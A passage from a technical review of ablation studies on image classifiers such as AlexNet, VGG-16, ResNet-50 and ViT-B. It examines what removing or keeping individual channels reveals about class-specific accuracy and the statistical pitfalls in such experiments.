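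Their best-known numbers come from AlexNet trained on Places. Removing a channel in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom". Places has 365 equally large classes, so those two losses account for about half of the overall fall. Removing another channel, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

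In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a channel that responds to trade signs on a white background did the most damage to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These classes have little in common except lettering. A channel can therefore matter a lot to a class without responding to anything specific to that class, so calling this one an "ambulance channel" would be misleading.

Selectivity was a better guide to this kind of damage. Removing a more selective channel lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a channel was removed, based on the channel's selectivity for each class. On channels from two separately trained copies of the network, it chose the right one of 365 classes 38% of the time, far more often than guessing would.

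Zhou and colleagues also removed random weighted combinations of a layer's channels to check whether individual channels are special. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a single channel generally did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random combination.

Zhou and colleagues then removed several channels one at a time. For each Places class, they removed the channel whose loss lowered that class's accuracy most, then repeated the search among the remaining channels. Averaged over the classes, removing five channels lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The layer has 256 channels, so removing about 4% of them can eliminate much of a class's accuracy. This experiment reports only the drop for the target class, so some of the ten channels may also matter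 for many other classes.

Networks differ in how much they depend on single channels. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the largest losses in class accuracy became smaller. Training with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which turned off a random half of its channels at each step, made the largest losses in that layer much smaller. ResNet-50 has batch normalisation throughout, so the losses of 23 and 50 points in the original AlexNet are a poor guide to what one channel does for black widows in ResNet-50.

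### How both results can hold

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed units one at a time from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 and measured both kinds of effect for each unit. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, close to what Morcos and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

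They then looked at 597 selective units whose removal had slightly improved overall performance. Removing one of these typically raised the loss on the unit's own class and lowered it on the others. Both median changes were tiny and similar in size. Because there are 999 other classes, the overall loss goes down even though the unit helps its own class.

Kanda and colleagues tested only the five images in each class that the networks classified best. Removing a unit can often leave the label of such easy photographs unchanged, as in the weak-rival example. Measuring the loss partly avoids this problem, but the results may differ for harder photographs.

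After many units were removed at once, networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units performed better than networks left with only one kind. This counts against the suggestion that selective units are simply harmful.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for why selective units seemed unimportant when removed. Selectivity tends to rise with depth, and in their small fully connected networks the early layers were more sensitive to removal. Ranking the units of all layers together by selectivity will therefore put many first-layer units at the bottom, even though every later layer depends on them. In their digit networks, removing the units that carried the least information about the class did more damage than removing random units, because most of the least informative units were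 in the first layer.

Within a single layer the pattern reversed, and removing the most informative or selective units from networks with ReLUs generally did more damage than removing random ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

But pooling can't explain everything. Morcos and colleagues still found a negative correlation in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network when they calculated it for each layer separately, and Kanda and colleagues found theirs within one layer. Amjad and colleagues found a weaker link in networks with batch normalisation, which both convolutional networks in the Morcos study used.

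### Classes that improve

Zhou and colleagues noticed that removing a channel slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, and they found no meaningful connection between the channel and those classes. Meyes and colleagues also found gains when they removed larger groups of filters from VGG-19. For each filter, they removed it and the filters with the most similar weights, up to 25% of the layer. Removing similar filters together makes it less likely that a near-copy will compensate for the missing one.

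Most classes got worse, but by different amounts. One class lost much more than the average at some layers but less at another. Some classes improved, mainly after smaller removals and in layers that mattered little to overall accuracy. The measure was top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the five with the highest scores. It is more lenient than class accuracy, so it could miss cases where the right label drops from first place to second.

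The effect is clearer in a much smaller network. Meyes and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The test set has roughly 1,000 images of each digit, so the gain is about 50 images, too many to attribute to chance.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had made the network get a few 5s wrong in order to get many more of the other digits right. Or the damaged network may simply have labelled more images "5", including many that were not 5s. Counting the other digits labelled "5" before and after the removal would help decide between these explanations.

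Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from this network. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone, which suggests redundancy. Gains could also exceed the sum of the separate effects. Removing one unit raised accuracy on 5s by 3.14 points and removing another raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) also reports accuracy gains from removing neurons, in a model that sorts music by genre. Removing the 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz had a more targeted effect than removing random neurons, and accuracy on country and pop went up.

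### Random removal in ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) returned to ResNet-50 and ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten copies of the network from different random starting weights. In each of the four groups of blocks, they set more and more channels to zero, either from most to least selective or in random order.

In the first three groups, removing channels at random lowered overall accuracy more than removing the most selective channels first. The opposite was true in the last group. The experiment used ten networks, so these patterns are unlikely to be specific to one training run.

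The result for the last group makes sense because the network averages those channels and calculates the class scores directly from them. One highly selective channel may affect only a few classes, but removing hundreds of them can damage hundreds of classes. Ranadive and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the Morcos study. However, that study reported no relationship in later layers. It removed one channel at a time, so other channels may have made up for each loss.

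Ranadive and colleagues also removed channels at different stages of training. In the first and third groups of blocks, removing selective channels did more damage in the first few passes through the training images than later. They concluded that many selective channels in the finished network are remnants of an early stage when the network relied on them more. Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing channels from a finished network can't show whether it needed to learn selective ones. So they trained networks whose channels were less selective.

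### Which claims have survived

Later studies have largely confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage. Zhou and colleagues found this too but interpreted it differently, and subsequent work found the same pattern in fully connected layers and in most of ResNet-50. The main exception is the last group of blocks in ResNet-50, where removing many selective channels at once does more damage than removing random ones.

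The broader claim that "cat neurons" are no more important than others holds only for performance averaged over all classes. A network that loses one may do much worse on cats. Removal experiments also provide little support for the idea that selective channels are harmful overall. The gains from removing them were small, and Kanda and colleagues got the best results from networks that kept both selective and non-selective channels.

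Zhou and colleagues were right that losing a single channel can seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that researchers will miss this if they look only at overall accuracy. Their evidence doesn't show that such channels detect whole objects. Gale and colleagues accept that removing the most selective units tends to reduce accuracy more on the corresponding classes than on others, but they attribute this to features only loosely tied to the class.

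The 2023 study reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether ResNet-50 depends on single channels for particular classes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still describes the two 2018 studies as using different measures of importance. Both measures are valid, but class accuracy is the relevant one for a question about black widows.

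### How many photographs make a real drop

Measuring each class separately leaves far fewer images for each result. If the network labels a share $p$ of $n$ photographs correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75% accuracy on 50 photographs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 6 percentage points. With 200 photographs per class, as in Places, it falls to about 3 points, and each photograph accounts for half a point of accuracy instead of two.

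This formula applies to a single measurement. In a removal experiment the same photographs appear before and after, so only those whose result changes tell us about the effect. Let $b$ be the number that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. If the removal made no difference on average to photographs of this class, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like the toss of a coin. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. When $b$ is larger than $c$, that probability is

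$$P = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If every change is a loss, this reduces to $2^{1-b}$. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Probability under chance | Drop with 50 photographs | Drop with 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 12 points | 3 points |
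| 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 16 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 12 points | 3 points |

Passing the test therefore takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, which is a drop of 12 points on an ImageNet class. Ten losses and four gains, as in the earlier example of changes that partly cancel, also make a 12-point drop, but they are much weaker evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

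The test is about black widow photographs in general. For the 50 in the validation set, the researcher can count how many answers changed when channels were removed, without estimating anything, because the network always gives the same answer for the same photograph and the same channels.

The "youth hostel" result passes easily. A drop of 23 points on 200 photographs is a net loss of 46 photographs. Even if all 200 had changed, with 123 losses and 77 gains, the probability would be only about 0.001.

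### The worst class out of a thousand

"Youth hostel" was the worst affected of 365 classes, and the largest of many measured drops is likely to be partly due to chance. The calculation above doesn't account for this, because it treats the class as if Zhou and colleagues had chosen it in advance.

Suppose that removing a channel changes the result for 6 of the 50 photographs in every ImageNet class, and that each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The removal then has no real effect on any class's average accuracy. But the chance that all six changes in a class are losses is 1 in 64, so about 16 of the 1,000 classes will show a drop of 12 points, and about 16 others will show a gain of 12 points. Overall accuracy will hardly change, and a researcher who looked only at the extremes could easily conclude that the channel was specialised for some classes and harmful to others.

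The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and rather strict, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For one channel and 1,000 classes, the threshold becomes 0.00005, and a class needs 16 one-way losses to pass, a drop of 32 percentage points on 50 photographs. Testing all 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer requires 256,000 comparisons, and a class then needs 24 losses, or 48 points. The ImageNet validation set is therefore too small to find moderate effects by searching every channel and class.

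Places is better suited to such a search because it has more photographs per class and fewer classes. With 365 classes and 256 channels, 22 one-way losses, a drop of 11 points, are enough. The net loss of 46 on "youth hostel" is well beyond that, unless many photographs also changed from wrong to right. The effect is very likely real, but the drop on new photographs may be somewhat smaller than 23 points.

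Zhou and colleagues took the largest drop over the same classes and photographs for both single channels and random combinations of channels, so luck should have inflated both results. Single channels still had larger effects, which suggests that luck alone doesn't explain the difference.

Their search for the ten most damaging channels has no such safeguard. At each step they chose, from about 250 channels, the one whose removal did the most damage, and they describe no separate images to check the choice. Suppose each removal changed the results for 10 of a class's 200 photographs at random. The worst of 256 channels would then typically show a net loss of about 8 photographs, or 4 points, and the search would repeat this selection at every step. The random channels in the comparison went through no such selection. The search therefore probably produced some of the gap of more than 40 points,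 but we can't tell how much without testing the same ten channels on new photographs.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so a researcher could use those to find the channels whose removal does the most damage and keep the 50 validation photographs for a single final test. The network learned from the training photographs and will do better on them, which may hide some of its dependence on a channel. But if the researcher chooses the class and the channels before looking at the validation results, losing six photographs and gaining none is again enough to pass the sign test.

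## Experiments that remove and keep the same channels

Removing ten channels may eliminate most of a class's accuracy, yet those ten may be useless without the rest of the layer. To find out whether the channels a class needs are also enough for it, a researcher has to test the same channels twice, once by removing them and once by keeping only them in the layer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with a scene-recognition network in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Melander and colleagues did it with ResNet-50 and ImageNet, but chose the channels differently.

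### Twenty channels out of 512

Bau and colleagues used a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of the Places dataset. They worked on the last of its 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 channels. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so everything the later layers use has to pass through those channels.

They ranked the channels separately for each class by forcing one channel at a time to output zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring how far accuracy on the class fell. The ranking used training photographs, and the later tests on whole groups of channels used 100 validation photographs per class, so a channel that ranked high by luck had no advantage in the test. Zhou and colleagues did not use separate photographs for ranking and testing when they searched for the ten most damaging channels.

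The accuracy they measured is not class accuracy. They scored the network on a two-way problem, telling one class from all the others, and balanced the two sides so that each counted for half:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{target photographs accepted}}{\text{all target photographs}} + \frac{\text{other photographs rejected}}{\text{all other photographs}}\right)$$

A network that accepts every photograph scores 50%, and so does one that rejects every photograph, so chance is 50%.

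The main example is the class "ski resort". The four channels that mattered most to it respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for the top 20 channels.

| Measure | Chance | Intact | Without the top 20 | With only the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ski resort" against the rest | 50% | 81.4% | 53.5% | 77.7% |
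| Choosing among all 365 classes | 0.27% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 2.1% |

The intact network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts is 31.4 points above chance. Without the top 20 channels it is 3.5 points above, and with only those 20 it is 27.7 points above. These 20 channels, about 4% of the layer, are close to necessary and close to sufficient by this measure. Results were similar on average across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class left mean balanced accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

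The second row is easy to misread because the chance level is low. Removing the 20 channels lowers accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 points, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. Places has 36,500 validation photographs, so this is a net loss of about 255 correct classifications. The number of ski resorts among them depends on the rule for turning the network's 365 scores into a yes or a no. If "yes" means that "ski resort" is the top label, the intact network recognizes about 63 of the 100 ski resorts and the damaged one about 7. That accounts for 56 of the net loss, and the other 200 or so came from other classes. Spread evenly, this would be about half a photograph per class, but if it came mostly from a few other snowy scenes, accuracy on those classes fell a lot.

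Classes probably share some of their important channels. The study labelled each channel by comparing the regions where it responded most strongly with outlines of objects, parts, materials and colours drawn by a separate program. The channels that best matched these concepts tended to be important to many scene classes. Snow and trees, for example, occur in many places, and the combination of channels seems to help the classifier recognise a ski resort more than any one channel does.

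Another experiment supports the ranking without overriding any channels. The researchers altered photographs almost invisibly so that the network gave them a chosen wrong label, such as "bedroom" for a ski resort. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the channels whose peak output changed most were the ones ranked as important for the true class or the false one. This evidence is only correlational, but it doesn't depend on using zero as the replacement value.

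### How Melander and colleagues choose channels

Ranking channels by removing them one at a time takes a separate run for every channel, and the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 output about 15,000 channels in total. Melander and colleagues instead estimated every channel's contribution from gradients, which took 4.1 hours for 50,000 photographs on one graphics processor.

A gradient gives the rate at which the top logit changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. The method they used, integrated gradients, adds up such changes along a path from a baseline image to the photograph. With ten steps, the contribution of a single position $j$ in a channel's grid is approximately

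$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{k}\Big(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

where $z$ is the top logit and $h_j^{(k)}$ is the output at that position when the input is $k$ tenths of the way to the photograph. With enough steps, the contributions across a layer add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the baseline.

The path matters when a score levels off. In the earlier example, the black widow logit is $3\min(a+b,\,1)$ and both channels are at 1. The gradient at the photograph is zero because a small change in either channel doesn't change the logit, so a method that uses only this gradient gives both channels a contribution of zero. Along the path, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0, and the logit rises until each reaches 0.5. Each channel therefore gets a contribution of 1.5, and the two add up to 3.

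Removing either channel from this example would still leave the logit at 3. A channel's contribution is its share of the score, which need not equal how much the score would drop without that channel. Only the removal and retention tests show whether ranking channels by contribution finds the ones that matter to the label, although Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure.

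The next step sums the contributions over each channel's grid, which leaves one number per channel for each photograph. For a block with 1,024 channels, this gives a table with 1,024 rows and 50,000 columns, one column for each ImageNet validation photograph.

The small network that groups the channels into modes is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. For a column of contributions $c$, it computes a list of loadings $\ell$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the column as

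$$\hat{c} = D\,\ell$$

Each column of $D$ is a mode, with one weight for each channel, and the loading is how strongly that mode is present in the photograph. Training adjusts the autoencoder, including $D$, to make $\hat{c}$ as close as possible to $c$. Melander and colleagues used three times as many modes as channels, so 1,024 channels had 3,072 modes. On average across the layers, the rebuilt contributions accounted for 85% of the variance in the originals.

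To link modes to classes, they correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 photographs with a list that has a 1 for each photograph of a given class and a 0 for the rest. They took the ranking for that class from the mode with the highest correlation.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on a particular training run of the autoencoder. For the black widow class, the combined weights of its modes in the last block stayed much the same when the random seed, the number of modes and other settings changed.

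### Results for black widows and other classes

For black widows, Melander and colleagues combined the two most correlated modes and removed 2% of the channels, which is between 5 and 41 channels depending on the block. Accuracy fell greatly on black widows but changed little on other classes. They describe the network that kept only selected channels as able to accurately classify only the target class.

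They give the 2% figure for removal but no matching figure for retention. If retention needed a larger share, the necessary and sufficient sets would differ. Both sets come from the top of one ranking, so the larger would still contain the smaller and would probably pass both tests, but that would be a less impressive finding than 2% suggests. Bau and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by putting the same 20 channels through both tests.

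The comparison across many classes is stronger evidence than the result for one spider class. The procedure was repeated with an autoencoder trained on the channels' activations instead of their contributions. Fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate accuracy on the target class when they were ranked by contribution modes.

Contribution modes also correlated better with classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. Part of that advantage arises because a contribution measures the effect on the logit of the network's top label, which is the panda logit for a photograph the network labels "panda" and the black widow logit for one it labels "black widow". For example, if a channel in the last block outputs 2 on both photographs, its activations are identical. But if its weight is 0.5 for panda and zero for black widow, and the baseline output is zero, its contributions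 are 1 and 0. The autoencoder never receives the correct labels, but its input depends on the network's top label. The removal test doesn't have this problem, because it measures how removing channels changes the network's answers.

To compare blocks, they summarised each removal curve by its area. Plot the ratio of the new accuracy to the old against the share of channels removed, and let $A_{target}$ and $A_{off}$ be the areas under the curves for the target class and the off-target class. The score is

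$$\frac{A_{target} - A_{off}}{A_{off}}$$

A negative score means that removal hurt the target class more. If the off-target ratio falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, its area is 0.5. If the target ratio reaches 0 when 20% of the channels are gone, its area is 0.1 and the score is −0.8.

Very different curves can have the same score. Suppose the off-target class keeps its full accuracy until the last channel is removed. A target class that loses half its accuracy when the first channel is removed, and no more until the end, scores −0.5. So does one that loses nothing until half the layer is gone and then loses everything. The first result suggests that half the photographs depend on a tiny set of channels, while the second shows that the class can do without the top half of the ranking. The score is useful for comparing two rankings in the same block, but it doesn't show how many channels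 the class needed.

The effect of removal rose sharply between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently at that depth. The network's structure also changes there. They number the blocks from 0 to 15, and ResNet-50's four groups contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, so block 7 is the first of the third group. At that boundary, the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024 and the grid shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14. Removing 10% of the channels therefore means removing 51 in block 6 and 102 in block 7. The number of modes also doubles, which may make it easier to find one that fits a single class. Structure is probably not the whole explanation, since the channels double again at block 13 and they report no second jump there. Testing a network with group boundaries at other depths would help separate the two explanations.

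They also tested dogs, a category that isn't one of the 1,000 labels. They marked every dog photograph, added all the modes whose correlation with those marks exceeded 0.2, and ranked the channels by the combined weights. Removing the top channels in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels preserved that ability and brought accuracy on everything else close to zero.

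### Weaker effects in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues applied the method at three places in each of the 12 blocks of ViT-B: the hidden layer of the MLP, the output of attention, and the residual stream after the block. A vision transformer has no channels in the strict sense, so they treated each hidden dimension as a channel and summed its contributions over the patches into which the model divides the photograph.

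In each of six trials, they drew ten target classes, paired each with a random off-target class and used ten photographs per class. Removal had its clearest effects in the running total, weaker effects in the MLP layers and the weakest in attention. This is expected, since removing a whole MLP or attention layer lowers performance by only about 10%. If removing the first channel caused that entire loss in the target class and none in other classes, the difference in area would be −0.1. Removal in the MLP approached this limit in layer 10 and had almost no specific effect in the last layers. In attention, it got about halfway to the limit in the last few layers.

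We would learn very little from a retention test on one of these MLP layers. The skip connection carries enough information past the layer for the network to keep about 90% of its performance with none of the layer's channels, so an empty set would count as sufficient at any threshold below that level.

In the running total, unlike in ResNet-50, activation modes correlated more strongly with classes than contribution modes did but were a worse guide to which channels a class needed. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in a class's activation mode, which respond most strongly to that class, hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of the dimensions most active for a class work against it.

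### A network that always answers "black widow"

Retention is supposed to leave a network that recognizes black widows and fails on everything else. A network that answers "black widow" to every photograph also produces this result, with 100% accuracy on the 50 black widow validation photographs and 0% on the other 49,950.

The two accuracies can't distinguish this useless network from a perfect spider detector. To tell them apart, the researcher has to count false positives, which are photographs of other things that the network labels as spiders. The table shows four possible networks.

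| Network | Black widows labeled correctly | False positives | Class accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of "black widow" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50 | 49,950 | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Loose detector | 45 | 4,995 | 90% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Tight detector | 45 | 50 | 90% | 95% | 47% |
| Perfect detector | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four would have 0% accuracy on other classes if the photographs they didn't call "black widow" received some other wrong label.

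Retention is likely to produce false positives. Suppose the test keeps only one channel in the last block, with a weight of 0.5 for black widow, 0.3 for tarantula and zero for every other class, and that all the constants are equal. If the channel outputs only 0.1 on a panda photograph, the black widow logit is 0.05, the tarantula logit is 0.03 and the panda logit is zero, because the test has removed the channels that normally contribute to it. The classifier therefore labels the panda a black widow, as it would any other photograph that activates the channel even faintly.

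The channel in this example may still be a good spider detector. If it outputs 3 on black widows and 0.1 on pandas, their black widow logits are 1.5 and 0.05, which are easy to tell apart. The top label doesn't show this difference because the channels that supported the other classes have been removed. A researcher could test for it by sorting all 50,000 photographs by their black widow logit and checking whether the 50 black widows come first.

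Melander and colleagues do not describe counting false positives, the photographs of other classes that the altered network labeled as the target class. The accuracies they describe are therefore not enough to prove their statement that the network could accurately classify only the target class. If they already ran the altered network on the whole validation set, they could count the false positives from a record of the label each photograph received, without a new experiment.

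The dog test may be harder to pass with one constant answer, depending on what counted as correct. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog. If each photograph had to receive the right breed label, a network that always gave the same answer would get less than 1% of the dogs right, and good accuracy would mean that the kept channels can tell breeds apart. If any breed counted as correct, a network that called everything a poodle would score 100%.

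Bau and colleagues' network had a balanced accuracy of 77.7% on ski resorts. A network that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so theirs wasn't doing that, but it may still have produced many false positives. A score of 77.7% means that the share of ski resorts accepted and the share of other scenes rejected add up to 155.4%. At one extreme, the network could have accepted 55.4% of ski resorts and no other scenes. At the other, it could have accepted every ski resort and 44.6% of the other scenes, or about 16,200 photographs.

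The network labeled about 770 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 2.1% over all classes, compared with 0.27% for a network that always answered "ski resort". At most 100 of those 770 photographs were ski resorts, so the 20 channels still support some recognition of other scenes. This makes sense if the channels respond to snow, trees and houses.

The removal results don't have the same weakness. When accuracy collapses on the target class but stays mostly intact on other classes, the network can't be giving every image the same label.

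### Choosing and testing on the same photographs

Melander and colleagues describe no split between the validation photographs they used to choose channels and those they used for testing.

With only 50 photographs per class, a mode can look related to a class on very little evidence. Suppose a mode is equally active on $k$ black widow photographs and inactive on all others. Its correlation with the class is then approximately

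$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{50}}$$

A mode needs to be active on only two photographs of the class to reach a correlation of 0.2, the level above which Melander and colleagues count it as related to the class. If both photographs show the same web from the same angle, the mode may list channels that respond to that particular web. This is much less likely in the dog test, because the category has about 6,000 photographs and a mode would have to be active on about 240 of them to reach 0.2.

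The overlap can't easily explain a collapse in accuracy, because a mode fitted to two odd photographs would mostly affect those two, or 4 points of class accuracy. It more likely distorts the number of channels needed. With a ranking tuned to these 50 spiders, removing 2% of the channels may be enough to stop the classifier recognizing them, but new spiders may require removing somewhat more. The comparison with activation modes should be less affected, since both kinds of mode had the same chance to fit the test photographs. Fitting and choosing the modes on ImageNet's training photographs would avoid the overlap, as Bau and colleagues did by ranking on training photographs.

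### Another class or another set of channels

Testing the same channels on photographs of an off-target class shows whether the damage is specific to black widows. To check whether the chosen channels matter more than any others in the layer, the control is a random set of channels tested on the original photographs.

Testing whether chosen channels matter specifically to one class requires removing random channels for comparison and measuring accuracy on other classes. Suppose that removing 20 chosen channels lowers accuracy on black widows from 80% to 20% and leaves pandas at 80%. If removing 20 random channels also lowers black widows to 25%, the class is fragile and the chosen channels matter little more than others. Now suppose that removing random channels leaves black widows at 78%, but removing the chosen ones lowers pandas to 20% as well. The chosen channels are then important, but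 not to black widows in particular.

Bau and colleagues partly ran the second control. They removed channels from most to least important and also in the reverse order, so the 20 least important channels serve as a comparison of equal size. That comparison is too easy because those channels were selected for doing little harm when removed, so random channels would be fairer.

Melander and colleagues used a random off-target class as a comparison and describe no random sets of channels for ResNet-50. This is less of a problem for their averages over many classes. When they draw targets and off-target classes from the same 1,000, fragile classes are equally common in both groups. The off-target curve then shows how removing channels chosen for another class affects a typical class, which is a good substitute for removing a random set. Activation modes are a harder comparison because they also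 come from a search for channels related to the class.

The argument fails for black widows alone, because a single class can be fragile. One could check this directly by removing the channels chosen for each of the other 999 classes in turn and measuring accuracy on black widows each time. With 50 photographs per run, this would take 49,950 classifications, about the same as running the validation set once. If accuracy on black widows fell more after removing their own channels than after removing any of the other 999 sets, fragility could not explain the difference.

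A random off-target class is also a weak test of specificity. ImageNet has five spider classes besides black widow, so a random draw picks one of them only about one time in 200. Channels that respond to spiders in general would easily pass a test against pandas or violins. Showing that the channels are specific to black widows requires testing them on tarantulas and garden spiders too.

### Channels that the ranking leaves out

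Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions for their modes, meaning those that raise the top logit, so a channel that lowers it gets no weight. Restoring the negative values would give such channels weight, but the ranking would still miss channels that only lower a rival class's logit, as in the suppressed-rival example.

The ranking also depends on whether summing over the grid comes before or after discarding negative values. Suppose a channel adds 5 to the logit at the spider's position and subtracts 4 elsewhere in the photograph. Summing first gives a contribution of 1, while discarding the negative values first gives 5. The equations for convolutional networks sum first, but for ViT-B, Melander and colleagues describe separating the signs before summing. Separating the signs first means a channel can rank high even though its effects nearly cancel. Channels in the early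 blocks of ResNet-50 tend to have large effects of both signs, so the order would matter most there.

Melander and colleagues also tried a different target, the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. On a correctly labeled photograph that difference is the margin, so a channel that lowers the second-highest logit would get a positive contribution. In the four layers they analysed, the autoencoder rebuilt these contributions about as well as it rebuilt those for the original target. They don't report removing or keeping channels ranked by the new target. That experiment would show whether the ranking they used had missed channels that the black widow label depends on.

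## Experiments that search for the set

Melander and colleagues rank a block's channels before removing or keeping any. This ranking can be wrong when a channel's effect depends on which other channels are present. Other researchers have looked for the important channels by altering many at once, either in random groups or with a mask that an optimiser adjusts step by step.

### Removing a random 5% of the network

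In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tried to predict how a classifier's output changes when part of the network is removed. They used ResNet-50, counting 22,720 filters across its 49 convolutional layers. They set the weights of a random 5% of the filters (1,136) to zero, which they note is not quite the same as removing them, and recorded the margin for each photograph. They did this for 100,000 random subsets, so each filter was zeroed in about 5,000 of the altered networks.

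Their method, COAR, then fits a linear model for each photograph. If $C_i$ is the $i$-th removed subset and $f(C_i)$ the margin that remained, the method chooses a score $w_c$ for each filter and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100{,}000}\Big(b+\sum_{c\notin C_i} w_c - f(C_i)\Big)^2$$

The score $w_c$ estimates how much filter $c$ adds to the margin when a random 5% of the network is missing. The predicted effect of removing a group of filters is the sum of their scores.

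Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on new random subsets. The correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. When they instead scored each filter by removing it alone from the intact network, the correlation was 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that COAR's scores account for only about 42% of the variation, and the single-removal scores for about 12%. Removing filters one at a time is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once.

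Two other sets of scores, both from integrated gradients, did worse than one-at-a-time removal. Melander and colleagues also used integrated gradients to compute their contributions, but this result doesn't directly test their ranking, because Shah and colleagues did not group the filters into modes and they spread the removals over the whole network.

COAR can detect some redundancy that single removals miss, but the signal is weak. In the earlier example of two redundant channels, the black widow logit is $3\min(a+b,\,1)$. If a random 5% of channels is removed each time, $a$ adds 3 to the margin only when $b$ is missing, about one time in 20, so its average effect is 0.15. Removing half the channels each time would raise that average to 1.5, but a network missing half its channels may no longer recognise anything.

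### Making ResNet-50 forget one class

To find filters that matter to one class in particular, Shah and colleagues compared each filter's scores on photographs of the target class, $T$, with its scores on reference photographs from other classes, $R$. They ranked the filters by a $t$-statistic,

$$\tau_c=\frac{\mu_c(T)-\mu_c(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_c^2(R)/|R|}}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's scores over a group of photographs. A filter that helps every class equally gets a value near zero, however important it is.

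Removing the top eight filters for the class "chain-link fence" lowered its accuracy from 66% to 20%, or from 33 to 10 correct answers on 50 validation photographs. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and a class-by-class comparison showed no significant drop in any other class, including those most likely to share filters with fences. Accuracy on the class also fell on two altered versions of ImageNet, one made of sketches, so the effect isn't limited to a few unusual photographs.

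Eight filters out of 22,720 is a very small group, but it isn't comparable with Melander and colleagues' 5 to 41 channels per block. Shah and colleagues could pick filters from any layer, so they could choose the most vulnerable points in the whole network. Their network also still recognised a fifth of the fences.

Shah and colleagues did not test whether those eight filters are enough for recognising fences, and COAR is poorly suited to predicting this because its scores were fitted on networks with 95% of their filters intact. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, where the scores were fitted with 10% of the filters removed, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test removed 15%. A test that keeps only 2% of a layer is much further from the fitting conditions.

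### Averaging over every context

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, score a channel by its average effect across kept sets of every size. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. With $n$ channels, and with $v(K)$ again standing for accuracy when only the channels in $K$ are intact, channel $c$ receives

$$\phi_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{c\}}\frac{v(K\cup\{c\})-v(K)}{\binom{n-1}{|K|}}$$

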